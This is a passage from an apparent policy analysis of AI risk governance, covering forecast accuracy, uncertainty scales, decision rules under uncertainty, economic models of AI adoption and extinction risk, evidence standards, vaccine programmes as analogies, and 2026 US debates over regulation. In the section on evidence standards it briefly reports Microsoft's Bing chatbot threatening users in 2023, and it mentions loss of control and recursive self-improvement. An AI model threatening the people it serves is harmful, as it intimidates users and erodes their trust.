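| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best SWE-Bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

The Olympiad forecasts come from the 2022 tournament and the others from a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI scored. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, yet they still underestimated revenue and cyber skills. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, which it did.

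The largest error was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Forecasts made this year have also gone out of date quickly. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert thought that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

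Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Governments that keep company staff off their panels can still ask them for forecasts and check the accuracy of those forecasts later. However, an executive who correctly predicts how fast AI will advance could still be wrong or biased about how dangerous it is.

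Raising every risk estimate in response would be a mistake, because the errors mostly concern what AI can do, and forecasts of its effects on the world have a more mixed record. Forecasters expected more public alarm than there was, but Todd notes that most of them correctly predicted little effect so far on employment and GDP. Panels should instead ask for estimates at several levels of capability, as the cyber and biology studies did, and repeat the survey every few months. They should also compare their forecasts with a simple continuation of the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat that baseline, and the group medians, though far more accurate than individuals, showed no clear advantage over it.

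AI systems can now make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several were statistically level with superforecasters on that benchmark, although the human forecasts it used dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, so adding weaker bots made the team much worse.

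A government could use such systems as an inexpensive check on its panel's estimates. But they have mostly shown skill at predicting events such as election results, while a minister usually needs to know how a policy would change a risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Answers to them are hard to score, whether they come from humans or from these systems, because only one of the possible policies is ever tried.

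### Reporting confidence and dissent

AISI's directors called the future of AI-driven research "highly uncertain", but a minister can't tell from that whether they meant a 5% chance of runaway progress or a 50% one. Climate scientists have worked on this problem for longer. The IPCC gives its authors two scales for expressing uncertainty and tells them to keep the scales separate.

The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities. "Very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors rate each finding by the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A panel could say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. It might also give a 50% chance that AI will double cybercrime by 2030, but with low confidence,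 because the data are poor and its members disagree.

To make the IPCC's scale more useful for AI, reports should always print the numbers next to the words. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading IPCC sentences took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended, and that adding the numbers helped. The scale also needs finer divisions for very small risks. As it stands, the biology experts' estimate would move from "exceptionally unlikely" at 0.3% to "extremely unlikely" at 1.5%, and few readers would notice that the risk had grown fivefold.

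A panel should also show how its members differ. If nine experts say 1% and one says 20%, the median is 1%, and a report that gives only the median hides the dissent. The tenth expert may have misread the question, or may be the only one who has seen a safeguard fail firsthand. For each estimate, a useful report would give the exact question and deadline, the median, the full range, the level of confidence and the dissenter's reasons in the dissenter's own words. Members should be able to dissent anonymously, since they again face pressure to defer to senior colleagues once the estimates are public.

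Knowing why a range of estimates is wide helps in deciding how to narrow it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. More discussion might reduce the disagreement, but it would do little for experts who are themselves unsure and need new evidence.

Panels can ask their members what evidence would change their minds, and governments can then fund research to gather it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted its result better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result and each other's forecasts, most participants slightly lowered their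 estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. Participants also said they would double their estimates if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

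## Deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence

A minister with a risk estimate still needs a way to turn it into a decision. Suppose the government could make companies test frontier models before release. The rule would cost £2 billion a year and prevent 60% of the £100 billion loss from a serious AI-enabled attack. If p is the chance of such an attack in a given year, the rule pays when

60p > 2, or p > 3.3%

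The three experts in the previous section put p at 1%, 3% and 10%. The rule saves £2.8 billion a year and passes if we use the mean of 4.7%, but it saves only £1.8 billion and fails if we use the median of 3%. The mean is the better guide here if the minister can't tell which expert is right.

The threshold is easier to work with than the estimates, since the minister only has to judge whether p is above 3.3%. But if the rule worked less well than hoped, and testing prevented only 40% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 5% and the rule would not be justified even at the mean estimate of p. A rule's effectiveness matters as much as how dangerous AI is, and the United Nations panel found few measurements of effectiveness.

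This is the expected-value rule. The minister adds up the expected costs of each option's possible outcomes and picks the option with the lowest total:

Expected cost of an option = Σ (probability of outcome × cost in that outcome)

Comparing policies by their expected losses requires probabilities, which experts can't agree on under deep uncertainty. It also treats a 1% chance of losing £100 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of £1 billion. That is reasonable for a government that faces many such risks and can recover from a bad year. It is much less reasonable when the country would never recover from the loss, because there would be no later years in which to make up for it.

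### Deciding without probabilities

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A minister who accepts this can't reject the testing rule merely because the experts disagree. But deciding whether the rule is cost-effective still requires the calculation above, so the weak form doesn't set a threshold for acting.

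The strong form of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to use a technology to show first that it is safe. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training came close to this. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) quotes the letter as asking for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". No amount of testing can prove that about a frontier model. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein also objects that regulation itself can be dangerous. If a testing rule delays a cancer treatment, people die, and the rule's supporters can't prove beforehand that it won't cause such a delay. Applied evenly, the strong form would forbid both the technology and the rule, but people tend to apply it only to the danger they already have in mind.

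Two more rules come from decision theory. To compare them, we can add a third option to the example, a ban on frontier models that would cost £30 billion a year and prevent the whole loss. All figures are in £ billion.

| Option | Cost if no attack | Cost if attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Testing rule | 2 | 42 | 12 |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under maximin, the minister compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. (The name comes from maximising the minimum payoff, which for costs means minimising the maximum.) The worst outcomes are 100, 42 and 30, so the minister chooses the ban. The minister would choose the ban even if the chance of an attack were one in a million, which is the main reason few governments would follow maximin consistently.

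Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same circumstances. If there is an attack, the best option is the ban, which costs 30, so the testing rule, which costs 42, has a regret of 12. If there is no attack, the best option costs nothing and the testing rule has a regret of 2. Under minimax regret, the minister picks the option whose largest possible regret is lowest, which here is the testing rule.

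Minimax regret usually favours moderate policies, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change which policy it recommends. Whoever drafts the list of options can therefore influence the decision. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, an overpriced insurance policy with a £60 billion premium and a £155 billion payout. Its total cost is £60 billion without an attack and £5 billion with one. Nobody would buy it, but it is the best option if an attack happens, so the testing rule's largest regret rises from £12 billion to £37 billion while the ban's stays at £30 billion. The minister then switches from the testing rule to the ban.

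Using probabilities, the minister would choose no rule if p is below 3.3%, the testing rule if it is between 3.3% and 70%, and the ban only if it is above 70%. Maximin and minimax regret avoid that calculation but still require some judgment about probability. Somebody has to decide that a £100 billion attack belongs in the table and that human extinction doesn't, presumably because extinction seems too unlikely. The two methods work better as a check on the choice made using probabilities. If the testing rule looks good on the mean estimate and also has the smallest regret, a minister can be a little more comfortable with it.

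### Acting for a year, or waiting for one

So far the minister has had to choose once and for all. Governments can usually learn something and choose again, which changes the calculation.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous and causes an expected loss of £40 billion a year, and a 90% chance that it causes no loss. The government finds out which is true after one year. The testing rule still costs £2 billion a year and prevents 60% of any loss.

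Without the rule, there is a 10% chance of losing £40 billion in the first year, an expected loss of £4 billion. With it, the government pays £2 billion for the rule and still has a 10% chance of losing £16 billion, for an expected total of £3.6 billion. In the second year, a government that knows whether the technology is dangerous uses the rule only if it is. There is a 10% chance that it pays £2 billion for the rule and still loses £16 billion, so the expected cost is £1.8 billion.

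| Policy | Year one | Year two | Total, £ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Permanent rule | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Wait, then act if dangerous | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Act now, repeal if safe | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

The case for acting now depends on the government being able to repeal the rule if it turns out to be useless. In practice repeal is uncertain, because officials and auditors acquire an interest in keeping the rule. There is a 90% chance that the rule will turn out to be useless, and leaving a useless rule in place costs £2 billion in the second year. Acting now is therefore better than waiting only if the chance of repealing a useless rule is above about 78%. Few ministers could honestly promise those odds unless the law had an expiry date.

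The economics behind this goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. Developers can wait and build later, but once they build, nobody can restore the land. The gain from keeping the choice open is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn.

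In the example, the permanent rule is the irreversible commitment. A government that expected to learn nothing would compare £7.2 billion for enacting it now with £7.6 billion for enacting it a year later, and would enact it now. If it expects to learn the truth, waiting costs only £5.8 billion. The quasi-option value of waiting is the difference:

7.6 − 5.8 = £1.8 billion

Opponents of regulation can argue that a government should keep its options open because laws are hard to repeal, but supporters can make the same argument because some technologies are hard to recall. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't get them back. Suppose that after a year of free release the testing rule would prevent only 20% of the loss instead of 60%. Waiting would then cost £7.4 billion, which is worse than even the permanent rule. Waiting and the permanent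 rule would cost the same if the late rule prevented 25% of the loss.

A rule can also slow learning. If testing keeps most models off the market, there may be too little experience with them to show whether they were dangerous. Suppose the government has only a 50% chance of finding out within the year with the rule in place, and keeps the rule if it doesn't find out. Acting now then costs £6.3 billion, and waiting is better again. But a testing rule can also speed up learning, because it produces test results. If the government has a 50% chance of learning the truth by waiting and is certain to learn it by testing, waiting costs £6.7 billion and acting now still costs £5.4 billion.

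Officials can easily abuse the option-value argument, because they can say "let's wait another year" every year. Waiting also depends on the evidence arriving in time, and AISI's directors have warned that it may not. A government can reduce this problem by preparing while it waits. *Radical Optionality* argues for building the capacity to govern AI now, whatever one expects of the technology. Trained inspectors and powers held in reserve are a small burden compared with a bad law, and they shorten the delay between learning of a danger and dealing with it.

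### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's case for delay depended on an unstated assumption that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Economists now disagree about AI because they disagree about whether the same assumption holds for it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. The government weighs gains and losses at their expected value. It learns about the risk by watching time pass without a disaster, regardless of how many sectors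 use the technology.

For a sector that both technologies suit equally well, the government should allow the switch when

N − O > mλs × [O/(r − g) + (D − 1)N/(r − G)]

The new technology produces N and grows at rate G, while the old one produces O and grows at rate g. The probability that a disaster is coming is m, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. The chance that the sector gets stuck is s, D is the damage relative to output, and r is the discount rate, which gives future gains and losses less weight. The left side is today's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that disaster strikes now and the sector is stuck, multiplied by the value of everything the sector would then lose.

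In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. This probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40, so the government lets more sectors use the new technology over time, slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

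Perhaps surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage is large. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power. Another is that when future output grows almost as fast as the government discounts it, a short delay loses very little of the total. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

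Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, a social media platform may profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. A single tax on using AI slows adoption in every sector but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt it, so the government may do better to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period and leave the rest unrestricted.

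The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and they are already out of date as a timetable, since over a billion people use conversational AI every week. The model also leaves out rival countries that might adopt the technology anyway. Acemoglu and Lensman list other gaps, including any extra aversion to large losses and the possibility that people would learn to use the technology safely by using it early.

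That last gap is the subject of Gans's model, which has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b, and if it is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance that the government discovers the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it. If the government can withdraw AI after bad news, its expected gain from full adoption is

b − md + β(1 − m)b

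Here m is the probability that AI is harmful and β is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected payoff in period one. The third is the benefit in period two, which the government collects only if AI proved safe. Adoption is therefore worthwhile when m is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from these payoffs.) If the damage is five times the benefit and β is 0.9, the government should accept a risk of up to 32%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 20%.

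Gans then compares this with learning in a laboratory, where evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses AI. In the table, an optimistic government is one that would adopt AI based on what it knows today.

| Effect of learning on early adoption | Government can reverse adoption | Government can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
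| Learning in a laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Whether to act now or wait for evidence depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before AI is in real use. By contrast, AISI can measure much of a model's ability to find weaknesses in software before the model is released. A single policy of speeding up or slowing down all AI would be wrong for one of these groups of harms.

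Gans's argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because society would discover the harm only by suffering it. It also assumes that the government learns of harms within one period, although companies hold most of the usage data. Learning from use also rarely requires full adoption. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a release to a million people would harm about 100 of them, which should be enough to detect the problem if someone is tracking harms. Limited releases with compulsory monitoring would provide much of the benefit Gans describes with far less risk.

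In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. This approach is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, even if the damage is greater.

### Growth against extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman compare financial gains and losses. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) instead asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. Jones calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

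People should keep using the AI as long as

v < growth rate / yearly extinction risk

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 in standard estimates and a person consumes about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Growth of 10% divided by a risk of 1% is 10, so they should start. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10. If the risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, and they should never start.

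How soon v reaches 10 depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however rich people get.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
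| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about whether to stop it in five years or forty.

In a second version, people take the whole extinction risk at once. With risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, they should accept 29%. Longer lives raise the limit so much because they are the same kind of good as the lives at risk. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Without longer lives, that is below the 4.9% limit for risk aversion of 2 but above the 1.9% limit for risk aversion of 3.

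Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out spending on safety and the option of delaying AI until it is less dangerous. It compares only AI now with no AI, a choice governments rarely face. A country that would accept a 4.9% risk should still wait if two years of safety research could halve that risk. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would reject that because only extinction rules out future generations, and they would set a lower limit on acceptable risk.

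Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. After allowing for the chance that the spending doesn't work, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Spending isn't justified when the risk is low and safety research achieves little. The weakest part of the main estimate is its assumption that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, because nobody has data on how effective the spending would be.

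### How much evidence is enough

All these calculations estimate the losses from acting too early and from acting too late. Political arguments about "evidence-based" AI policy often cover only the losses from acting too early. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, mostly academics, wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that such standards can stop governments from ever getting the evidence.

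They argue that the existing evidence is biased in predictable ways. Companies publish what suits them. For example, Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot after it threatened users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure, and it is easier to train a model not to openly insult a group of people than to find its subtler prejudices. Records of past harms also leave out harms that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings.

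Companies also have a reason not to create evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help the other side in court. Without a duty to document dangers, a company may be legally safest if it puts nothing in writing.

Their historical example is tobacco. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison supports less than they suggest. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the industry kept asking for more proof. This shows that people with an interest in delay can keep raising the standard of proof after the evidence has met it, but not that governments should act where strong evidence has never existed, as with loss of control over AI.

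Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules address the lack of evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and Britain one, its AI institute.

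The worked example supports reporting duties. Suppose the government will learn whether the technology is dangerous only if companies have to report what they know. Without reports, its best policy is to keep the testing rule for both years, at a cost of £7.2 billion. With reports, it can repeal the rule if the technology is safe, and the cost falls to £5.4 billion. A reporting duty would therefore be worth up to £1.8 billion, even if it never prevented an attack by itself.

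The example also shows why different policies need different standards of evidence. The £2 billion testing rule is worth its cost once the probability of an attack exceeds 3.3%. A minister who won't act unless an attack is more likely than not is setting the threshold at 50%, which would be right only if the rule cost £30 billion, 15 times as much. Costly or irreversible measures need stronger evidence, and the two groups agree on this more than their titles suggest.

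In a longer article in 2025, Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors moved closer to their critics. They wrote that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to prevent regulation, and recommended policies that generate evidence as well as respond to it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action when they test a model in good faith. Casper and colleagues had complained that five authors had company ties that the 2024 article didn't disclose. The 2025 article lists its authors' interests.

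One remaining disagreement is over marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Bommasani and co-authors want governments to focus on it, which makes sense for fraud or bioweapons, where AI can be compared with existing tools. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculation, so a government that waits for a firm figure may wait indefinitely. But they understate the downside of registering models, which they describe as some unintended paperwork. Reports can also leak, and a regulator with too few staff may collect thousands of pages that nobody reads.

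For substantive rules, the 2025 article suggests agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which response. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly proposes triggers that would automatically bring in stricter controls. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But somebody has to test for it often. AI matched a team of virologists years before most experts in the biology study expected, so a law that used this result as a trigger would have needed its stricter controls ready the day the law took effect.

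## The case for calculated risk-taking in policy, and the case against

People who call for risk-taking in AI policy can mean taking a risk on new rules or on the technology itself. A government takes the first kind of risk when it writes controls for an ability no model has yet, because the controls may not work. It takes the second when it lets companies go on developing that ability. People who favor one of these risks often reject the other. President Trump's administration is willing to take risks on the technology but is wary of new rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants Congress to try new rules because he thinks the technology is advancing too fast.

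### Betting on the technology, betting on a policy

The case for letting a technology proceed despite some danger is that delay also does harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If a new treatment would save 10,000 people a year, a six-month delay would result in about 5,000 deaths, though nobody could name the people it would have saved. Some knowledge also comes only from using a technology, as in Gans's model. The case against is that the people a technology harms may have had no say in it, and that some harms are permanent.

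The case for adopting an AI policy before anyone knows whether it works is that if every government waits for evidence, none will produce any. But an untested rule costs money from the first day and may be hard to repeal. It can also give false confidence. If a regulator approved models using a bad test, hospitals might trust those models more than if there had been no test.

### What officials get blamed for

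Officials don't weigh these risks as the public would, because they get blamed for some mistakes much more than for others. A medicines regulator that approves a drug that kills 100 people will face their families at a public hearing, but if it delays a drug that would have saved 1,000, most of the bereaved families will never know that the drug could have helped. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 American law requiring proof that drugs worked had more than halved the number of new drugs. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall was due to the law.

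Ordinary people make similar judgments. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. Many refused a vaccine against it even when the vaccine would kill fewer children than the disease.

This suggests that officials are too cautious, but blame can also make them too relaxed. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A minister who prevents an AI disaster will get little credit, because nobody will see what was prevented. These incentives discourage officials both from approving useful products and from preparing for rare dangers, so they don't by themselves support looser or tighter rules for AI.

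### What makes a risk calculated

A calculated risk is a decision made before the evidence is complete, with its possible losses estimated, limited and monitored. A government taking such a risk states in advance what it expects to happen, by when and how likely that is. It caps the loss at an amount the country can bear. It also chooses early warning signs, sets a stopping rule for what it will do if they appear, and makes one named person accountable for the result.

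Where it can, the government also backs several attempts at once. Suppose a vaccine has a 40% chance of working. If a government buys six, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6⁶ = 95%

If all six attempts relied on the same untested idea, they might all fail for the same reason, and the chance could be close to 40% again. The attempts therefore need to rely on different ideas.

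### Vaccines bought before the trial results

In spring 2020 the United States launched Operation Warp Speed and Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build large production lines, because most candidate vaccines fail. The two governments paid for doses and factories while the trials were still running.

The US government backed six main vaccine candidates, two using each of three technologies, and spent about $18 billion. Pfizer would get $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses only if the regulator authorised its vaccine, while other companies received development money that they would keep even if their vaccines failed. By December 2020 Britain had signed contracts for five vaccines at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending.

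Some of the purchases disappointed. Sanofi and GSK delayed their vaccine because it worked poorly in older people, AstraZeneca's never got American authorisation, and Britain cancelled its order from Valneva. But the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were about 95% effective in trials, and Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. Warp Speed had promised 300 million doses by January 2021, so everyone could see that it missed that date by months.

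The spending was justified even before the results were known. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the total cost of the pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. An $18 billion programme would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by little more than 0.1%. Even a 10% chance of reducing it by 2% would have had an expected value of $32 billion.

Governments were mainly risking money, since the largest American trials still enrolled at least 30,000 people each and regulators waited for the data. But other people bore some of the risk. American law shielded the manufacturers from most lawsuits, so anyone with a rare vaccine injury had to rely on a government compensation scheme. Poorer countries also waited longer for vaccines because rich ones had bought so many of the early doses.

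### The swine flu programme of 1976

An earlier American vaccine programme failed. In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million.

The virus never spread beyond the base, but vaccination began in October. Officials stopped it in December, after about 45 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people. The added risk was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases in all.

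Making the vaccine was a reasonable precaution, but a 1978 study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg concluded that it was a mistake to treat making it and using it as one decision. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, had asked what evidence would justify storing the doses instead of injecting them. His colleagues never settled on an answer. They had an argument for vaccinating right away, since flu might have spread faster than nurses could give the injections. But by October they had seven more months of evidence and no rule for acting on it.

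Sencer lost his job in 1977. He would surely also have lost it if a pandemic had killed thousands while the vaccine sat in a warehouse, which may be why going ahead with vaccination seemed safer.

### What carries over to AI

| Condition | Vaccine purchases, 2020 | Swine flu, 1976 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated bet | Doses by a set date | No agreed probability | No agreed probability |
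| Cap on loss | Mostly the contract price | Budget capped, injuries not | None for the worst harms |
| Parallel attempts | Several technologies | One national programme | Several companies, which adds to the danger |
| Warning signs | Trial results | Flu and injury reports | Tests and incident reports |
| Stopping rule | No authorisation, no use | None agreed in advance | Mostly companies' own promises |
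| Person responsible | Named leaders | Sencer, in effect | Nobody for the industry as a whole |

Governments can meet these conditions for most AI policies. A reporting rule, for example, has a known cost, and legislators can give it an expiry date and say what would count as failure. Governments can also try several versions. California and New York have set different deadlines for reporting incidents, so officials could see which deadline produces more useful reports. A federal law that overrode the state rules would end that comparison.

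Many uses of AI can meet these conditions too. A hospital can try a diagnostic model on 1,000 consenting patients, have doctors check every result, and stop if the model misses more tumours than the doctors do.

Frontier development is different, partly because running several attempts has the opposite effect. With vaccines, one success was enough. If a single company's model could cause a catastrophe, one failure is enough. Suppose six companies each have a 2% chance of causing one, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does is

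1 − 0.98⁶ = 11%

A company also takes the risk again with each new generation of models. If the risk is 0.5% per generation, the total risk over 20 generations is nearly 10%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a risk that looks acceptable to one company, for one model, may be unacceptable to a country.

No one can cap the loss if an AI model's weights leak or an attack spreads across borders, whereas a vaccine buyer could lose only what it had spent. People could also decline the vaccine. A patient whose operation is cancelled because criminals used AI to shut down the hospital never accepted that risk, and may never have used the model. Strangers like this patient bear much of the possible loss, even though much of the benefit goes to the company and its customers.

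### Washington's preference for adoption

Tanner and colleagues describe the Trump administration's approach to AI as voluntary, "adoption-first" and focused on security. Trump defended it at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, calling AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" instead of "robust".

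The difference matters because someone who opposes only global rules could still accept a strong American law. Both reports continue with "or anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence, his term for AI), which suggests he meant more than international rules.

Trump's main reasons are that regulation would hold back a valuable technology and could make America lose its lead over China. His administration does regulate AI where it sees a threat from China. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule on advanced chips in five countries, to keep Chinese companies from using them remotely.

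This policy is a bet on the technology. Its intended benefits are clear, but the administration has not published criteria for ending it, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would persuade the administration that voluntary arrangements had failed.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei published a plan for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks they need more time.

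The plan, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check the models and could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Capability thresholds would hold back any model whose safety and security had not kept pace. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

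The newest element is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to find problems before a flawed model influences its successor. The company could still use its older models in the meantime, so the wait would delay research by less than the full 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days, a quarter or less of the time Amodei wants the law to require. He calls the wait an experiment, and safety researchers can use the new model during it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed training its next models by at least six weeks.

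Nobody knows whether 60 days is enough, so requiring that wait by law would also be a risk. Congress could make it a calculated risk by requiring evaluators to publish how many serious problems they found during each wait that had been missed in earlier tests. The wait could shrink if they found none over several generations of models, and it should grow if they kept finding problems on the last day.

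### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). In September he had already described the alarm over AI as a political ploy by major players (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

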